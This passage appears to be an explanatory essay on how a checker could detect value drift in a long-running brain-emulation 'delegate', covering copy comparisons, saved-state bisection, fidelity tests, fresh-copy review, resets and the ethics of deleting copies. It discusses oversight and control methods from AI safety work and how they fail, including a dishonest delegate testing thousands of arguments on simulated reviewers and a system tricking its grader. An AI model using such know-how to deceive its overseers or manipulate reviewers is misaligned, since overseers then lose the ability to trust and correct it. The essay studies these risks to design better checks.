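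Even a sincere explanation may not be the real cause, as with Fred's reason for wanting to kill Steve. The sealed questions could help if the checker asks them regularly. Suppose the delegate says that an argument it discovered in year 2,400 convinced it that strangers' suffering doesn't matter. If its answers began to change in year 2,250, in the middle of a long period of isolation, the argument is probably a rationalisation. The original may still decide that the argument is good, but should judge it knowing that the delegate began to care less about strangers before it discovered the argument.

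Some changes will remain unexplained, but the checker doesn't have to treat them all the same way. Yudkowsky proposed that as people's future selves become more distant from their present ones, their recommendations to do something should lose weight much faster than their warnings not to. If people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody can yet understand, that may not justify filling the world with cheesecake now, but it is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecake that exists. Similarly, the checker could be more willing to delay an action than to start one because of a conclusion it doesn't understand. This would limit the harm from a delegate that had drifted towards strange ambitions, but it would help less with one that had drifted into indifference, because that delegate wouldn't give warnings when it should.

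## Comparing copies and saved states

A living person remembers being tested and may behave differently next time. A simulated delegate is a computer program, so a checker can avoid this problem by keeping a *saved state*, a stored snapshot from which a computer can run the delegate again, and testing a copy started from it. Deleting the copy afterwards erases its memory of the test. The checker can also start many identical copies, give each a different experience and inspect their simulated brain cells while they think.

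These comparisons don't require an answer key. They can show whether the delegate's moral answers depend on chance, when those answers changed, and sometimes what changed them.

### Shulman's short-lived workers

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how people could use copies of whole-brain emulations to produce a trustworthy workforce. These emulations simulate a brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. Shulman's "superorganism" is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

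Copies of a saved state all start with the same motives and loyalties. Testers put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and watch their software directly, until they clearly understand what the copies are loyal to. They then start fresh copies to do the real work. Because experience could change a copy's values, each one works only for a short time before it is deleted and another copy of the same state replaces it. The members of the superorganism agree to this deletion.

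Testers might probe a copy's honesty by staging a situation that gives it an apparently unguarded chance to send itself money. They can repeat the test as often as they like, since no copy remembers the earlier attempts. Repetition is useful because an agent that tells the truth once may still lie another time, as the MASK results showed for language models. But a copy may guess that it is being tested if the original person knew about such methods.

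Shulman had soldiers, police officers and treaty inspectors in mind, and recognised that the same method could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian government permanent. Staged tests show how a copy behaves in its first hours. That is enough for a copy that will work for only a few hours, and could be enough for Armstrong's week of theorem-proving, but a value delegate has to think for much longer than the tests last.

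The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a workforce of brief copies of one mind could be much less innovative. Copies that adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to merge what they have learned. If ten copies of a delegate each spent a year mastering a different moral theory, the checker couldn't combine them into one person who understood all ten.

### Agreement between copies

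*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman co-wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, considers how an institution run by AI systems could keep the same values for millions of years. It is mainly about newly designed AI systems, but many of its methods would also work with emulations. For important decisions, it suggests starting many copies of the original system, giving each copy a different summary of the situation, with the arguments in a different order, and comparing their judgements.

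A delegate's checker could do this in four steps:

1. Start 25 copies from the state saved on the first day.
2. Vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order in which each copy reads the main arguments.
3. Keep the copies apart while they think about the same question, and record each answer.
4. Calculate how often two copies picked at random agree.

If 20 copies answer yes and five answer no, two copies picked at random will agree two thirds of the time. The most even split possible, 13 to 12, gives 48%. The variation in the second step is essential because, if the software contains no randomness, identical copies with identical input will always give the same answer, and their agreement provides no evidence.

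Comparing copies' answers can reveal drift that happens by chance, and taking the majority answer can cancel it out. Suppose each of 25 copies has a 20% chance of drifting, and every drifted copy gives the wrong answer. If the copies drift independently, the chance that at least 13 are wrong is only about 1 in 2,700. But suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that makes every copy drift, and that otherwise each copy has a one in nine chance of drifting on its own. Each copy still has a 20% chance of drifting overall, but the chance of a wrong majority is now about 10%, and adding more copies won't reduce it.

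Copies of one person have many such causes in common. They would all inherit a copying fault, and they would probably all find the same arguments persuasive. Evolutionary debunking arguments, for example, hold that natural selection gave people moral beliefs that helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that these are arguments for drastically revising human values. They consider the arguments good test cases for AI because a system that goes wrong in response to them is likely to have other weaknesses. If the original person would find such an argument overwhelming, all 25 copies might give up the same values. They might also all agree because the argument is sound.

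The checker may learn more when the copies disagree. If their conclusions depend on the order in which they read the arguments, and they think the order shouldn't matter, *AGI and Lock-in* counts this as a reason to suspect drift. However, the original may have had no settled opinion, in which case a small push either way could decide the answer without any change in values.

*AGI and Lock-in* also suggests letting the copies discuss their differences and advise on how to brief further copies. This could correct misunderstandings, but the checker should keep the answers the copies gave before the discussion. Otherwise, a persuasive copy that had drifted could talk the others into agreeing with it, and the checker would have no record of the original disagreement.

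### The delegate and its earlier self

The checker can also compare a long-running delegate with its own past. For example, it could save the delegate's state on the first day and at the end of every century. In year 3,000, it could ask the delegate how much a stranger's pain matters, then start a copy from the first-day state and ask it the same question. The copy can answer questions that nobody thought to ask before the copying, which a set of sealed answers doesn't cover. The checker can also ask the same question 100 times, restarting from the same snapshot and changing the wording slightly each time, to see how much the original's answers vary by chance.

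The saved state also improves other checks. By running it on the planted tasks, the checker can measure how often a faithful copy fails them. The checker can also ask the delegate to predict what its first-day self would say, then ask that self, which produces new predictions with known answers. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends something similar for AI systems that work under a central judge. Supervisors would check that each system has fairly accurate beliefs about what the judge would say, and separately that it is motivated to act on them. They can compare the beliefs with the judge's actual answers, but they have no answer key for the motives.

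If the delegate in year 3,000 disagrees with its first-day self, the checker can find when its answer changed. It tests the state from year 1,500, and if that still gives the old answer, it tests one from the middle of the later period. With 30 centuries to search, about five tests will find the century of the change, if the answer changed only once. The checker then knows which of the delegate's conclusions came before the change, and doesn't have to discard them all.

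Saved states also let the checker investigate why a value changed, using an experiment that nobody could do with a living person. Suppose the delegate stopped caring about strangers during a century of isolation. The checker could restore the state from just before that century and run it again several times, sometimes with company and sometimes alone. If the copies with company usually keep their concern for strangers and the isolated copies usually lose it, the isolation probably caused the change, even if the delegate says a good argument did.

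Each repetition requires another century of simulated life, and a change made up of a thousand small steps may have no single cause. The original might also accept some changes that happened only because of unusual circumstances, for example if the person learned something important from loneliness.

### Tests of the copying itself

To find a fault that a delegate already had on its first day, the checker has to compare it with the living person, because the saved first-day state has the same fault. Linssen and Koene (2025) proposed a broad set of tests for this purpose in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They use “fidelity” to mean how closely the emulation's behaviour corresponds to the original's.

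Some of their tests examine the simulated brain cells, such as how often they fire and whether they fire together. These can catch technical errors. For example, a simulation calculates brain activity in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, cells may fire together when they shouldn't. Other tests examine what the person can do, such as finding a way through a maze, holding a sequence of letters in mind, telling a story or remembering events from their own life. Testing memory of life events is important because software that reconstructs a brain from scans may miss some connections between cells, which could erase or distort memories.

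The aim is to match the original's scores, not to get high ones. Linssen and Koene expect an emulation of a dyslexic person to be dyslexic too. A delegate that reads much faster on its first day than the original should therefore worry the checker, even though it would do very well on planted tasks.

These tests mostly measure competence fidelity. They include the type of card-sorting test that the patient EVR passed. Some come closer to measuring values, such as tests of prosocial behaviour (helping and sharing) and a questionnaire about spiritual change. But a questionnaire relies on the emulation's honesty and self-knowledge, and a person can behave helpfully for many reasons. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity.

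They also warn that leaving a biological body behind could reasonably shift someone's personality, needs, desires and goals. They suggest this may be a reason to give the first tests right after copying, when the results mostly reflect the new hardware rather than later experience. This is good advice for a value delegate, because every later comparison relies on the first saved state. The tests can show that a gross copying error is unlikely, but the checker could still start with a copy slightly less kind than the original.

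### Review by a fresh copy

Once the checker has a first-day state it trusts, it can ask a fresh copy made from that state to review the delegate's work. The copy reads the delegate's conclusion, the reasons for it and the history of how the delegate's views changed. It can question the delegate before it accepts the conclusion, rejects it or says that it can't tell. Of these comparisons, this is the closest to asking the original.

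The reviewer may not understand what it reads. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined meeting "galaxy Joe", an improved version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. In galaxy Joe's ideal world, patterns of light bounce between tiny machines, carrying out a computation that ordinary Joe has no concepts for. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness and to abstract jazz, but says it probably isn't conscious. He also says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Ordinary Joe can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or become an alien.

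A fresh copy could spend years studying the background, but the more it learns, the better it can follow the delegate's argument and the more chances it has to drift in the same way. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a partial solution, in which less-informed versions of a system supervise better-informed ones. The supervisors would look for a short, faithful summary that makes a less-informed version confident that the better-informed one has broken a rule the less-informed version never wanted broken. For example, if a 900-page theory of personhood could be accurately summarized as "most of your friends don't count", the original could reject it without reading the rest. This would prevent some disasters, but it could also block moral progress, since a slave owner would reject an accurate summary of the case for abolition just as quickly.

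A fresh copy may also understand the argument and still be wrong to accept it. It has the same blind spots the delegate started with, so a bad argument that convinced the delegate will probably convince the copy too. A dishonest delegate could use the unlimited computer in Christiano's construction to test thousands of versions of its case on simulated reviewers, then submit the one that persuades nearly all of them. Adding more copies of the same person as reviewers wouldn't help. Copies of other people would have different blind spots, but also different values.

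### Checking the persuasion instead of the conclusion

A checker that can't judge a conclusion may still judge how somebody came to believe it. Carlsmith, crediting a discussion with Shulman, considers whether the same method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If a brilliant speaker can convince people of anything, their agreement is poor evidence that the speaker is right.

Copies make it easy to test how much agreement depends on the delegate's persuasiveness. The checker could have the delegate argue to 100 fresh copies that strangers' suffering doesn't matter, and to another 100 that it matters as much as their own. If the delegate convinces 90 of the first group and 85 of the second, it is very persuasive, and the checker has learned almost nothing about whether strangers' suffering matters. The test requires the delegate to try its best both times, but a delegate that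 wants a particular result could argue badly for the other side.

Carlsmith points out that this test gives the wrong answer in some cases. People become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. A harmful idea may also change people only through its content. Carlsmith's example is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it but would call it a revelation afterwards.

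The checker could also look inside the simulated brain. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, have studied ways to tell from a neural network's internal activity whether it did well for the usual reasons or for an abnormal one, such as tricking whoever graded it. A similar method might distinguish a person who follows an argument because it seems sound to them from one who follows it because it bypasses their judgement. The checker could then screen arguments on short-lived copies before the delegate read them. Nobody has such a method for human brains, and training one would require agreed examples of good and bad persuasion.

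A more modest test is whether the change is reversible. The checker could convince a copy of the new view and then give the copy the best arguments against that view. If nothing can change the copy's mind, the view may be a trap that people enter easily and can't leave. But someone who has understood why slavery is wrong should also be hard to argue out of that belief, so firmness alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

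In later work, Christiano suggested protecting people's deliberation by asking them at short intervals, such as every hour, to look at the person they have become and say what share of their value was lost in the change. The AI's final score would be

F × (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × (1 − lₙ),

where F is the people's eventual rating of the AI's actions, from 0 to 1, and each l is the loss in one interval. If the AI replaced somebody with an obedient impostor, the loss for that interval would be close to 100% and the score would fall almost to zero, however well the impostor rated the AI later. The people don't have to know what they will ultimately value, but they do have to understand enough to notice tampering. Christiano expected many problems with this way of combining the ratings.

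The long timescale is one such problem for a value delegate. With yearly reviews, a loss of 0.01% a year would leave only 37% of the value after ten thousand years, and no person could judge their own losses that finely. The formula can also make the opposite error. If each version of the delegate fully approves of the next, as the successive Armstrongs did, every loss is counted as zero and the result is perfect preservation, even if the delegate's values have drifted.

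### Resets and the notes between them

Shulman's solution to drift was to stop each copy before it had time to change. A checker could do the same with a value delegate by dividing ten thousand years of reflection among ten thousand copies. Each copy would start from the first-day state, work for a year and leave notes for the next.

The notes soon take a long time to read. If every copy leaves ten pages, copy 3,001 inherits 30,000 pages. At 40 pages an hour and eight hours a day, reading them takes 94 days. The last copy needs 312 days and has less than two months left to think. Shorter notes would save time but leave out reasons, so later copies would have to take more earlier conclusions on trust. The copies would also lose whatever they couldn't write down, such as a sense of which arguments are promising.

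Drift can also spread through the notes. People discussing similar designs have worried that one short-lived copy might have a false philosophical revelation and pass it on to the others. Each new copy of the delegate begins with the original's values, but it then reads the work of thousands of earlier copies, who think exactly as it does and whom it has every reason to trust. If copy 2,400 wrote a persuasive argument that strangers don't matter, copy 2,401 may accept it on its first morning and spend the year developing it. If several copies did each year's work separately, random mistakes would often disappear, but a mistake the original is naturally prone to would return every time.

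Resets therefore prevent some kinds of drift much better than others. They remove drift caused by ageing, boredom and long isolation, which is also the drift most likely to damage a delegate's work on planted tasks. In the earlier example, 20% of delegates drifted, and half of those became less competent as a result. If resets prevented exactly that half, the chance of drift would fall to 10% before any testing. This is slightly better than the 11% that planted tasks achieved without resets, but the tasks would no longer add anything, because a clean record would leave the chance at 10%.

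On the other hand, notes are easier to check than changes in a brain. The checker can give a fresh copy all the notes except one and see whether it still reaches the same conclusion. It can also plant an argument containing a logical error in the notes and see whether the next copy finds the error or builds on it. This would test how critically the copies read their predecessors' notes, though the checker would have to remove the argument afterwards.

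*AGI and Lock-in* recommends resetting AI systems frequently when a task needs little background, and supervising them closely when it needs a lot. An institution that feared drift enough could go further and forbid any line of thought that made its systems disagree, even if this stopped progress in philosophy. That might suit an institution that only enforces a treaty, but not a value delegate, whose purpose is to do philosophy.

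### What the tests do to the copies

These comparisons would require many simulated lives. In the example with 950 questions about value, the delegate spent ten years on each, so giving every question to 25 copies would take 237,500 years of simulated life. The checker might end most of those lives by deleting the copies. *AGI and Lock-in* itself warns that frequent resets and some of its tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds.

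Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To find out what Emma values, the company secretly places her in staged situations and often tricks her into thinking she has escaped. It erases her memories, alters her when she makes undesirable choices, and deletes many copies of her. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change.

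Emma is probably conscious and has the mental abilities of an ordinary adult. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, including destruction, deception and constant surveillance. They argue that even a 1% chance that she has human-like interests would mean this treatment needs justifying, because it involves so many copies and so much simulated time. Storing the copies instead of deleting them would help only partly, since someone would have to ensure that they were never destroyed.

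One reply is that the original can consent in advance. Emma couldn't agree to the process that created her, but the original of a value delegate is an adult who can read the whole plan before being copied. Hanson made a similar point about emulations in general, which could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The original could also agree to unannounced tests, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug.

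Some people might accept deletion easily. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. Someone who cares about psychological similarity might think that deleting a copy made last night is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. However, Shulman acknowledges that the survey did not ask about copies that exist side by side.

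Advance consent seems fairly convincing for a copy that lives for an hour, because the copy is still almost the same person who agreed. Advance consent is much less convincing for a delegate that has lived for a thousand years and has friends and projects the original never knew about. Bradley and Saad observe that a mind that changes drastically may not keep consenting to what it once agreed to, and a delegate's mind is supposed to change.

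People in experiments can normally withdraw. A delegate that has drifted would have a good reason to withdraw from testing, but if delegates can't withdraw, the checker may be experimenting on somebody who objects. One compromise would be to let any delegate retire to a comfortable simulation and have the AI then stop acting on that delegate's conclusions. The checker could also limit deception to short tests that cause little distress. This would be kinder and might prevent some dishonesty, because a delegate that learned how many of its copies the checker had deceived and deleted could start lying for reasons the original person would understand.
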